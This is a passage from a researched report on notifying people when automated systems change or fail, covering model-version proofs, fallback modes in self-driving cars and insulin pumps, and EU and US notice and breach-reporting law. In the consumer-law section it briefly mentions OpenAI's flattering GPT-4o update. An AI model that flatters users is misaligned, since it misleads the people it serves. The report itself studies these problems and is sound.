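A provider could spare outsiders much of this work by proving which model it is running. The simplest tool is a content hash, which works for a model's files as well as for the text of a system prompt. Replicate identifies each model version on its service by such a hash and keeps old versions available. A researcher who tested a version in March can use its hash to request the same version in June. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample, but Replicate's system shows that the technology is practical.

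As with a prompt, though, a company could attach a false hash. Even if the weights are public and a customer can confirm that the hash matches the published file, the host could still run something else.

Signed responses make it riskier for a provider to lie about which version of a model it is using. The provider attaches a statement to each answer, giving the model's hash and perhaps the hashes of its system prompt and classifiers, and signs the answer and statement together with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a patient later disputes some advice, she can prove which version the provider claimed to be using, and the provider can't change that claim. But the signature proves only who made the claim. A provider could still sign a false one, either deliberately or by mistake, for example if a routing fault sent the request to a different model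 from the one named.

Special hardware can close part of that gap. Some chips can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed report of the code and data they loaded. An auditor could compare that report with the hash of the safety-tested model without the provider revealing its weights. This replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's maker, and it adds cost and complexity, especially for a model spread over many chips. The report also has to cover everything that shapes an answer, because a report that covers only the weights would stay the same if the provider added an instruction to the system prompt.

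Such proofs would also miss some faults. The compiler bug of August 2025 could produce a worse answer even when the weights were correct, so a hash of the weights would still have matched. Providers and outsiders would still need to test the model's answers.

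## Vehicles and medical devices that drop into a fallback mode

The charity that compared a chatbot's answers in March and June could collect more answers if the first results were unclear. People in and around an automated car have far less time. When the car can no longer drive normally, it prompts a driver to take over, or stops on its own if nobody can.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

Some cars drive themselves on certain roads but still need a driver who can take over on request. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers such systems at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It sets out what happens when the system reaches its limits:

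| Time since the request began | What the car does | What the driver gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Keeps driving, perhaps more slowly | A light with a sound or vibration, and a picture of hands on a steering wheel |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Keeps driving | A stronger warning that includes vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a safe stop and turns on its hazard lights | A more urgent signal, such as flashing red |
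| After stopping | Switches the system off but leaves the hazard lights on | No automated driving until the next engine start |

As soon as the takeover request begins, the car stops any film the driver is watching on its built-in screen, but a film on her phone keeps playing.

A car that keeps travelling at 130 km/h for ten seconds after first warning its driver covers about 360 metres. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most it should normally use, it needs another 160 metres to stop. A driver who never responds travels more than half a kilometre after the first warning. The driver behind her may see no special signal until the hazard lights come on at the end of the ten seconds.

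When the car can foresee that its automated mode must end, as at the end of a permitted stretch of motorway, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before that point if she ignores the request. The FAA similarly recommends an early warning before an autopilot disconnects. After a severe failure, the car can start its safe stop at once.

An emergency manoeuvre is different because it is meant to avoid an imminent crash, and nobody could use a long explanation in those few seconds. The car shows the driver a light and must generate an emergency-braking signal, but its hazard lights come on only if it ends up stationary.

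To guard against mode errors, the regulation also says that when the system switches off, the car may not move automatically into another mode that continuously steers or controls its speed. Otherwise, a driver who had just taken the wheel might not know how much of the driving she had to do. The car must also record each takeover request and safe stop, with the reason, the time to within a second, and the software version. An investigator can therefore establish which version was running, whereas most chatbot users cannot find out which version produced an answer.

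### A safe stop with nobody at the wheel

Passengers in a robotaxi have no driver to ask why it is stopping. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, require a vehicle that drops into a fallback mode to stop in the safest place the traffic and road allow, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. The vehicle must signal its intention to passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights, and can drive off again only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Where safety depends on remote staff, passengers must also have a way to call them.

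In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft of one of the two new instruments, Regulation 185, on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a car-security company, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from those that don't. In a system that needs one, the car must bring itself to a safe state if the person does not respond.

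The new rules set fewer exact tests than Regulation 157. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road, according to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Manufacturers can design warnings that suit their vehicles, but the warnings could differ between makes.

Suppose a driver presses the button to take over from an automated car, then turns to calm a crying child. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed letting the car resume automated driving in such cases instead of stopping. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the car would have to notify the driver promptly that it had cancelled the handover, and why. Without that message, the driver could reasonably believe that the car was no longer driving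 itself.

### What turquoise lamps tell people outside

Pedestrians can't see these dashboard signals. Some manufacturers want to put turquoise lamps on the outside of the car to show when it is driving itself. *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), from the engineering standards body SAE International, gives guidelines for the lamps' performance and use. It is the latest version of recommended practice J3134, first issued in 2019.

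Mercedes-Benz builds the lamps into the front and rear lights and the side mirrors of cars with Drive Pilot, its system for driving in motorway traffic. The lamps glow continuously while the system is active. The company also wants police to be able to tell whether a driver looking at a screen is allowed to.

The rules on these lamps vary by place. California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024) describes an experimental permit for studying how other road users interact with the lamps. The California State Assembly described the study as a two-year pilot and noted that the US road safety regulator had not required such lamps. According to Just Auto, Nevada's permit covers production cars of model year 2026 and lasts until the state changes its law. A UN working group on lighting decided in spring 2026 to keep discussing the lamps, and a working draft leaves open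 whether countries could still ban them.

Experiments give mixed evidence about whether markings help. In *Effects of Marking Automated Vehicles on Human Drivers on Highways* (2020), Fuest, Feierle and colleagues had 40 people drive in a simulator through roadworks, a traffic jam and a lane change, with and without a marking on the automated car. The marking made no difference to when they changed lanes, how much distance they kept or how they rated the car's driving. The researchers suggest that the car's cautious driving may already have revealed that it was automated. People might also adapt after many encounters, which a single session can't show.

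A signal that people respond to can also mislead them. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people each make 50 street crossings in virtual reality. A display on the approaching car normally came on when the car was giving way, and people trusted the car more with the display than without it. The first time the researchers turned on the display while the car kept going, 35 percent of participants walked into the road. Because the display indicated what the car would do next, it was more useful than a lamp that shows only that the car is driving itself, but also more dangerous when it was wrong.

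Neither experiment tested whether people understand that a car has entered a fallback mode, and the turquoise lamps aren't designed to show it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) describes a September proposal for a steady light that doesn't flash and changes brightness only to dim at night. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), an earlier proposal from an association of lighting experts, includes draft specifications under which the lamps come on only in fully automated mode. A car making a safe stop is still driving itself, so its lamps would probably look the same as they did before the fallback began.

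Hazard lights are therefore the main signal of a fallback. Experts preparing the UN rules had broadly agreed that a car should signal the start of a safe stop to people around it. But drivers also use hazard lights when they double-park, break down or join the back of a traffic jam, so people who see the lights know to be careful but can't tell whether the car is about to move.

### The Cruise car that pulled over after a crash

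On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. It braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

The software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs. The software briefly detected them but did not keep track of her.

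Pulling over is sensible after many minor crashes. The European Union's rules likewise require a fully automated vehicle to aim to stop after an accident and then reach a minimal risk condition. The safest place for this car was where it had already stopped, but its software had misinterpreted the crash, an error that a warning lamp could not have corrected.

A warning might still have helped if it had come before the car moved. If the car had loudly announced that it was about to pull over, then paused for several seconds, a bystander would have had a chance to shout or signal for it to stay put. That would have worked only if the car could respond to the bystander, or if remote staff were watching and could hold it in place. Rescuers, by contrast, needed to know that the car had dragged her, which could affect where they looked for injuries, and that it would not move again while they worked.

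Regulators needed the full sequence to decide whether Cruise's other cars were safe. By the time Cruise met officials the next day, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired to investigate. Staff played video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted the picture. The firm concluded that Cruise's staff had relied on the video to show officials what happened and had not set out to deceive them.

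Even on that generous reading, showing the video was a poor way to inform anyone. An official can watch a stuttering video without realising that a second movement matters, just as pilots can look at a mode code without taking it in. One sentence would have been enough: "After the car stopped, it moved again and dragged her 20 feet."

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the video it saw ended at the first stop. It learned of the dragging from another agency, received the full recording on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In early press statements, Cruise described the hard braking but left out the dragging, so the public had an incomplete account for about three weeks.

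In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash. A year later the company admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 electricity customers at its height, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

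Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that they sometimes ask for confirmation before going ahead. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

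A small shortage of staff can create a long wait. Suppose Waymo could answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrived. After half an hour, 60 cars would be waiting, and the newest would need six minutes to reach the front. These numbers are invented, but they show how a check that normally takes seconds can leave a working car blocking the road for minutes. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which would be hard if they treated each request separately.

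From the pavement, a car waiting for confirmation would look much like one that had broken down or had orders to stay parked. The difference mattered to several groups:

- Passengers needed to know whether to wait or get out, and whether it was safe to open the door.
- Drivers behind needed to know whether the car would move soon or whether they should find a way round.
- Police directing traffic needed to know which junctions were blocked and how to get a car moved.
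- The city's emergency managers needed to know early that this was a problem across the fleet, because the next blocked street might be on an ambulance's route.

Waymo was best placed to see the overall pattern, since the requests were going to its own staff. During the blackout it told its fleet to pull over and park so it could return cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company published its explanation on 23 December, three days after the power cut, which was useful to journalists and regulators but too late for anyone stuck behind a car on Saturday. It later began updating its software to give cars more information about regional outages.

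The Cruise crash did far more harm to one person, but the blackout is a better test of whether a notice would help, because the cars stood still long enough for people to act on one. Nobody could have explained to the woman under the Cruise car what it was doing in time to help her. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could cause much worse trouble in an earthquake or a fire.

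### Insulin pumps that return to manual mode

The person most affected by a mode change in an automated insulin pump is the one wearing it. The pump reads a glucose sensor under the skin and adjusts the background supply of insulin every few minutes. If it stops adjusting and the wearer doesn't notice, her blood sugar can rise or fall for hours while she sleeps.

The first such system on the US market, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, fell back in two stages. If the sensor stopped giving reliable readings, or the pump had delivered insulin at its upper limit for four hours, it switched to a fixed rate based on the wearer's recent needs. It could keep that rate for up to 90 minutes. If the problem continued, it returned to manual mode and delivered the rates that the wearer and her doctor had programmed. Insulin kept flowing, so this fallback was less abrupt than a car stopping in the road, but the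 wearer had to do more herself, often starting with a finger-prick test.

*Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) reports on 92 children and young adults. They spent 65.5 percent of the time in automatic mode in the first month and 51.2 percent in the sixth, by which point about 30 percent had stopped using the mode. These figures include times when people chose to switch it off, so they don't give a rate of forced exits.

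*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019), by Lal, Basina and colleagues, helps to explain why people stopped using automatic mode. Of 79 patients, 26 stopped within a year, and 62 percent of those 26 gave sensor problems as the main reason. Both studies came from specialist clinics, where patients probably had more help than most.

The pump's alarms reached the right person and prompted an action she could take, but many people still abandoned the feature. Even a clear alarm is an interruption at three in the morning, and it becomes exhausting when the same fault returns every few nights. Medtronic's later 780G pump needs less attention, and in the company's data its wearers spent more than 90 percent of their time in automatic mode. Reducing the number of exits from that mode probably helped them more than better-worded alarms could have.

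### What to announce, and through which channel

An emergency notice should state what the machine will do next and what the person should do. A pump wearer who sees "Automatic mode off" knows that something has changed, but she also needs to know whether insulin is still flowing and whether to test her blood sugar. Likewise, people near a stopped robotaxi need to know whether it will move. The cause can usually come later, unless it affects what the person should do.

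The following messages are examples of how a company could do this:

| Person | Channel | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Light, sound and vibration | "Take the wheel now, or the car will stop." |
| Robotaxi passenger | Speaker and screen | "We are waiting for permission to cross. Please stay inside. The wait is about six minutes." |
| Driver behind | A distinct light | The car will stay where it is, so go round if it is safe. |
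| Pedestrian beside the car | Loudspeaker, then a pause | "This car is about to move. Stand clear." |
| Police or emergency dispatcher | A call and a live map | "Forty cars have stopped. Here is where they are and how to move them." |
| Pump wearer | Vibration, sound and screen | "Automatic dosing has stopped. Your preset dose continues. Check your glucose now." |

There is not yet a standard for the distinct light. Turquoise lamps could signal a fallback by flashing, but the September proposal rules out flashing. That restriction is reasonable, since a lamp with several patterns would be harder to learn, and people already understand hazard lights as a general warning. A written message on the back of the car might be clearer, but only to people who can read it in time.

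Spoken warnings have limits too, since deaf pedestrians won't hear them and visitors may not understand the language. If every robotaxi announced every routine stop, people would soon ignore the announcements, much as doctors override drug alerts. A company could reserve announcements for when a vehicle is about to move after a collision or a fault, when its sensors may have missed someone nearby.

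When a failure affects a whole fleet, the most useful notice may be a call to the city before most residents see a problem. The company would need to agree in advance whom to call and when, such as once 20 cars have waited longer than two minutes. The December power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, so the company would also need a channel that still works when ordinary phone calls fail.

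## Laws that require notice before a system changes

A company that changes its own software chooses the date, so it could warn people a week earlier. Some laws in the EU and the US require advance notice. Legislators wrote these laws separately to protect workers, consumers, small businesses and patients, so whether someone hears about a change depends mostly on their legal relationship with the company making it.

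A food delivery platform in the EU might use a dispatch system that gives each free courier two scores out of 100 when an order comes in. One estimates how fast the courier will deliver, based partly on past trips. The other measures how far the courier's earnings that day have fallen behind everyone else's. Each score counts for half of the total, and the courier with the highest total gets the order. The platform then decides that speed should count for 80 percent.

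| Courier | Speed | Behind on pay | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina, on a scooter | 90 | 30 | 60 | 78 |
| Jonas, on a bicycle | 60 | 80 | 70 | 64 |

Under the new weights, this order goes to Amina instead of Jonas. The system works as well as before, but it now has a different objective. Jonas's pay will fall, and he may well think it was just a quiet month.

### Workers

Jonas's best protection is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers people who work through an app, whether they are employees or self-employed. A platform must inform them before it introduces changes that affect working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance. The information must be in writing and in plain language, and must include the main parameters the system uses, their relative importance, and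 how a person's behaviour influences its decisions.

Couriers get a short version of the notice that covers the features that directly affect them, and they can ask for the full version. Their representatives get the full version without asking, while national authorities get it only on request.

If Jonas is an employee, the platform must also consult his representatives about decisions likely to lead to "substantial changes" in how it uses such systems. The representatives may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the reasonable cost. If he has no representatives, the platform must inform him directly of such decisions. If he is self-employed, he still gets the notice, but his representatives can use their rights under the directive only to protect his personal data. An employee's union could therefore argue against the new weights before the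 platform decides on them, while a self-employed courier may hear of them only after the decision.

The directive sets no minimum notice period, so a message at 11 p.m. about a change at midnight would arguably comply. It also does not expressly require the platform to point out what is different. Jonas could receive an accurate four-page description of the new system, read on page three that speed counts for 80 percent, and not remember that it used to count for 50. A more useful notice would read, "From 1 March, speed will count for 80 percent of your score instead of 50. Bicycle couriers will probably get fewer orders." The platform could estimate that effect beforehand by running last month's orders through the new weights.

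The requirement to explain how behaviour influences decisions is also important. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers by cutting their access to shifts when they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A notice that listed only "reliability" as a factor would have been true, but a courier deciding whether to strike would have needed to know that striking could reduce their access to shifts.

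Directives take effect mainly through national laws, which were due by 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted theirs and that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, counted four by the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists with the other three. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

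Until a country has put the directive into national law, a courier there generally can't enforce it against a private company. Other laws may help in the meantime. For example, German works councils already have a say over software that monitors employees. Once the directive is in national law, a platform that breaks the directive's rules on automated systems risks fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same ceiling as in EU data protection law.

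The AI Act contains a weaker duty for workplaces. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it puts a high-risk system into service or uses it at work. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour, as the dispatch system does when it scores couriers on past trips. But the employer only has to tell workers that they will be subject to the system. Once the platform has done that, Article 26 doesn't require it to notify them again when it changes the weights.

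artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* explains that this duty leaves existing rules on consulting workers in place. It mainly adds a minimum for workplaces that those rules don't reach.

### Consumers, restaurants and other users

The platform also deals with people who order food and with the restaurants that cook it. Four EU laws might require it to notify them, or require an AI company to notify its own customers:

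| Law | Trigger | Who hears, and when | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Directive | A change to a digital service beyond what keeps it in line with the contract | Consumers; reasonably in advance if the change harms their use in more than a minor way | No right to cancel if they can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost |
| Digital Services Act | A significant change to the terms of an online service | Users of the service; no set time | Small platforms need not describe how they recommend content |
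| Platform-to-Business Regulation | Any proposed change to a platform's terms for businesses | Business users; at least 15 days ahead | Legal obligations and urgent dangers, such as fraud or malware |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Use of personal data for a new purpose | The person the data describe; before the new use | The person already has the information |

The Digital Content Directive comes closest to imposing a general duty to announce changes in a chatbot. It has applied to new contracts since 1 January 2022, and it protects consumers who provide personal data in exchange for a service as well as those who pay money. A provider may make such a change to an ongoing service only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, and only at no extra cost to the consumer. The provider must also tell consumers clearly about the change, even if the effect is small. OpenAI explained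 its silence about the flattering GPT-4o update by saying it had expected the effect to be subtle, which would not by itself be an excuse under this directive.

However, a provider must give advance notice only if the change harms the user. Suppose the woman who asked about ibuprofen subscribes to an assistant, and its provider plans to switch to a model that is faster but worse at medical questions. If the switch harms her use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider must tell her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She then has at least 30 days to cancel free of charge. But the provider is the first to judge whether the harm is minor, and it will probably consider its average user, for whom the new model may be an improvement.

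The Digital Services Act requires online services to inform users of significant changes to their terms. An online platform's terms must describe the main criteria it uses to recommend or rank content, and why some count for more than others. If a video site stops favouring recent clips and starts favouring those that keep people watching, it must rewrite that description and, if the change is significant, inform users. But the site could retrain its recommender on new data and get very different results without having to update the description, as long as it was still accurate.

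Restaurants have the clearest notice period. If the delivery platform also started listing faster restaurants first, it would have to revise its terms, because the Platform-to-Business Regulation requires them to describe the main ranking criteria. It would have to give restaurants at least 15 days' notice, or longer if they need time to adapt, and they could leave before the change took effect. The directive that protects Jonas's income doesn't set a minimum number of days. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, so businesses should check its status before relying on it.

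GDPR could also apply to the couriers. If the platform had collected their locations only to show customers where the food was, it would have to tell couriers before using the same data to score their speed. If it already used the data for scoring, a new weight in the score would probably not count as a new purpose.

The United States has no general equivalent of these duties. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to quietly and retroactively change their terms to use people's data in new ways, such as training AI. The agency has taken this view since at least 2004, when it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, over a privacy policy that the company had changed after collecting customers' data.

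The FTC's warning sets no notice period and gives no one a right to be told about a change. The agency has to investigate and bring a case, and its argument is strongest when a company has broken a promise. If an American delivery platform never promised to spread orders evenly, it breaks no promise by stopping.

### People subject to decisions

The woman the bank refused in May has a different problem because she never used the model that scored her. Article 26 will require the bank to tell her that it is using a high-risk system to make or support a decision about her, but not that the system has been updated. If this duty had applied in March and May, the bank could have sent her the same notice both times.

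The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

- From 2 December 2027, the rules apply to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. These include employment, education and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes.
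- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The right to an explanation in Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions, but it covers only decisions based on listed high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems don't apply until December 2027. A person refused a loan before then would probably struggle to use this right.

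If a company put a high-risk system into use before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The delivery platform therefore has a reason to make large changes before the relevant date. If it redesigns its dispatch system in November 2027, the system could stay outside most of the Act for years. The same redesign in January 2028 could make every duty apply at once, including the duty to inform staff.

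### When a change counts as substantial

Under the AI Act, an unforeseen change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or changes its intended purpose is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment. A change is unforeseen if the provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. If another company made the change, that company takes over the provider's legal duties.

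The clearest example in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is a retailer that buys a system to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a tool that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be substantial if the original assessment did not cover them. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose corporate members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, contributed support or comments to the series in which the paper appeared.

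Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system every year on recent applications, which could slightly change how well it performs for different demographic groups. Or it might lower the shortlist cut-off and adjust the scoring weights through a vendor-supplied settings page. CERRE points out that such adjustments can change the risks even when the code and training data stay the same. The delivery platform's move from 50 to 80 percent is the same kind of change.

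Whether a change counts as planned depends largely on how the provider wrote the first assessment. If a dispatch vendor had assessed its system with speed weighted anywhere from 30 to 90 percent, a move to 80 percent would be a planned change. CERRE calls the breadth of the assessment a strategic choice. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but spares the provider and its customers later assessments. Testing the whole range in advance could also protect couriers better than testing one setting. The Commission planned guidelines on substantial modification for 2026, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and they could settle some of these cases.

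Even a clear answer wouldn't help Jonas much, because a substantial modification triggers an assessment rather than a message to the people affected. The provider must list planned changes in the instructions it gives to the business using the system, so the platform would know what might change, but the couriers would not. Ferrario and Hatherley proposed their disclosure threshold to cover permitted changes like these.

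### Patients and pre-approved changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers plan changes in a similar way. Ordinarily, a company must submit a new application to significantly change an approved device. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

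Ferrario and Hatherley describe the FDA's early design for these plans, which combined a list of expected changes with the methods and controls for making them safely. The FDA's December 2024 guidance adds an assessment of each change's benefits and risks. A plan for a stroke-triage tool might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the tool still finds at least 90 percent of strokes in patients over 75. The manufacturer could then release a retrained version that finds 91 percent, but the plan wouldn't cover one that finds 88 percent.

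The FDA recommends that a device's labelling explain that the device has a predetermined change control plan and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the manufacturer should revise the labelling to summarise what changed. The plan should also describe how users will be told about updates. By law, the FDA can require labelling that explains how to use the device safely as it changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

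This gives a hospital more information than the AI Act's instructions do, because it covers changes the manufacturer has actually made as well as those it might make. But "users" usually means clinicians, and patients have no separate right to be told. Revised labelling can also go unread. The guidance sets no general notice period before a new version is switched on, so a doctor could start a shift with a tool that had changed overnight, as the plan allowed.

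Approving changes one device at a time can also miss their effects on other devices. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery. A second system monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to sound its alarm sooner for those at high risk. The provider of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. If an 80-year-old man now scores as medium risk instead of high, the ward system will wait longer to sound the alarm, although nobody has changed that system or tested it with the new scores.

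CERRE concludes that the update, judged on its own, would probably not be a substantial modification. The nurses would still have good reason to want to know about it. Someone at the hospital needs a list of which systems feed which others, so that a notice about one system also reaches the people who depend on the systems it feeds.

In Europe, the Omnibus may also change which law governs such information. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can then limit the overlapping AI Act requirements. What a hospital must be told about changes to some medical AI could therefore depend mainly on medical device law.

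### Who hears about the new dispatch weights

In a country that has put the Platform Work Directive into national law, the duties come out like this:

| Person | Must the platform tell them first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employed courier | Yes | The change affects pay and the organisation of work |
| Representatives of employed couriers | Yes, in detail, with consultation if the change is substantial | They can question the plan before the platform carries it out |
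| Self-employed courier | Yes | The right to notice doesn't depend on employment status |
| Applicant for a courier job | No, only by the first working day | Earlier information covers only the software used in hiring |
| Restaurant | Only if the platform changes its terms | Dispatch weights are unlikely to appear in them |
| Customer | Probably not | The app works as before, and the food may arrive sooner |
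| Pedestrian | No | No law gives bystanders a right to notice |
| National authority | No, only on request | The directive requires no automatic report |

If a platform changes its system to reward speed, couriers may ride faster on crowded streets and endanger pedestrians. The directive requires the platform to assess the risks its systems create for employed couriers and forbids it to put undue pressure on them. These rules may protect pedestrians indirectly, but nobody has to tell them or the city about the change.

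The remaining duties may not apply if the facts differ slightly. If a mapping fault makes the system underestimate how fast bicycles are, Jonas loses the same orders, but the platform can't give advance notice of a change it didn't plan. Incident-reporting rules might apply afterwards. If the platform operates only in the United States, no general federal rule entitles him to a warning. The International Labour Organization adopted a treaty on platform work in 2026, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

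General-purpose assistants fall outside these laws more easily than dispatch systems do. In one of CERRE's examples, a company gives all its employees a chatbot, and personnel staff use it to summarise CVs before ranking candidates by hand. CERRE considers it unclear whether this use makes the chatbot a high-risk system. Suppose the provider retrains the model and its summaries start to emphasise career gaps. A mother returning to work after five years might miss the shortlist as a result. She has no contract with the provider, and the company gets no notice under the Digital Content Directive because it is a business customer. There is also no original conformity assessment against which to judge whether the change is substantial.

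The law may not require notice even when a company deliberately changes its assistant's objective. EU consumer law requires traders to disclose paid placement in search results, which may or may not cover an assistant's recommendations. If it does, the kitchenware shop would have to disclose Brightwell's payments whether or not anything had changed. If the shop then dropped the sponsor and told its assistant to recommend whichever kettle earned the shop the most, none of the advance-notice duties described here would clearly require it to tell the customer. No outside company would be paying for the recommendation, the shop would be using no new personal data, and its terms never described how the assistant chooses. The customer would still believe that the assistant was looking for the best kettle for her.

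## Laws that require notice after an incident

If a thief copied the kitchenware shop's customer list, EU law would give the shop 72 hours to report the theft to a public authority, and might also require it to notify the woman who bought the kettle. California's data-breach law took effect in 2003 and many governments followed, so researchers have had time to study whether such laws work. Laws on AI incidents are much newer. They also set reporting deadlines, but they don't require notice to the person affected.

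### What a company must do after a data breach

Under GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it, as Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, explains. Suppose the shop discovers at nine on Monday morning that an intruder has copied the names, addresses and card numbers of 5,000 customers. Articles 33 and 34 set out what it has to do:

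1. Report the breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, by nine on Thursday. If it reports later, it must give its reasons. It can skip the report only if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
2. Describe the breach, the kinds of people affected, the cause, the consequences and its own response, according to HDPA's *Notification of data breaches*, a page from the Greek authority. Details that the shop doesn't have yet can follow later.
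3. Decide whether the breach is likely to put customers at high risk. If so, it must tell them too, without undue delay, though the law sets no number of hours.
4. Explain to them in plain language what happened, what may follow, what the shop is doing about it and whom they can contact.

The shop doesn't have to write to customers if it had encrypted the card numbers so that the thief can't read them, or if it has since acted to make serious harm unlikely. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, it can make an equally effective public announcement instead. According to Advisera's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the shop must document every breach, including those it doesn't report, so that the authority can check its decisions. The authority can order the shop to tell its customers. Thomas Helbing writes that a company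 that fails to notify risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

Customers therefore hear about fewer breaches than the authority does. If the shop emails 40 customers' delivery dates to the wrong supplier, there is some risk to them but probably not a high one, so the shop only has to tell the authority. The EU's data protection authorities explain in their guidelines that the higher threshold protects people from "notification fatigue". That concern should be taken seriously, because the clinicians accepted fewer reminders as the number per visit rose. Reporting to an authority doesn't take up customers' attention, and it lets someone outside the company question its judgement that the risk was low.

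The two thresholds may soon merge. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for notifying the authority to 96 hours and requiring those reports only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EU's data protection bodies supported both changes. In summer 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that governments and the Parliament were still negotiating. Limiting the reports would spare authorities much paperwork. But if the shop wrongly classed a serious breach as minor, neither the authority nor the customers would be told, and the mistake would go undetected until someone inspected the shop's records.

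### Incident rules for AI

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
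- serious harm to property or the environment.

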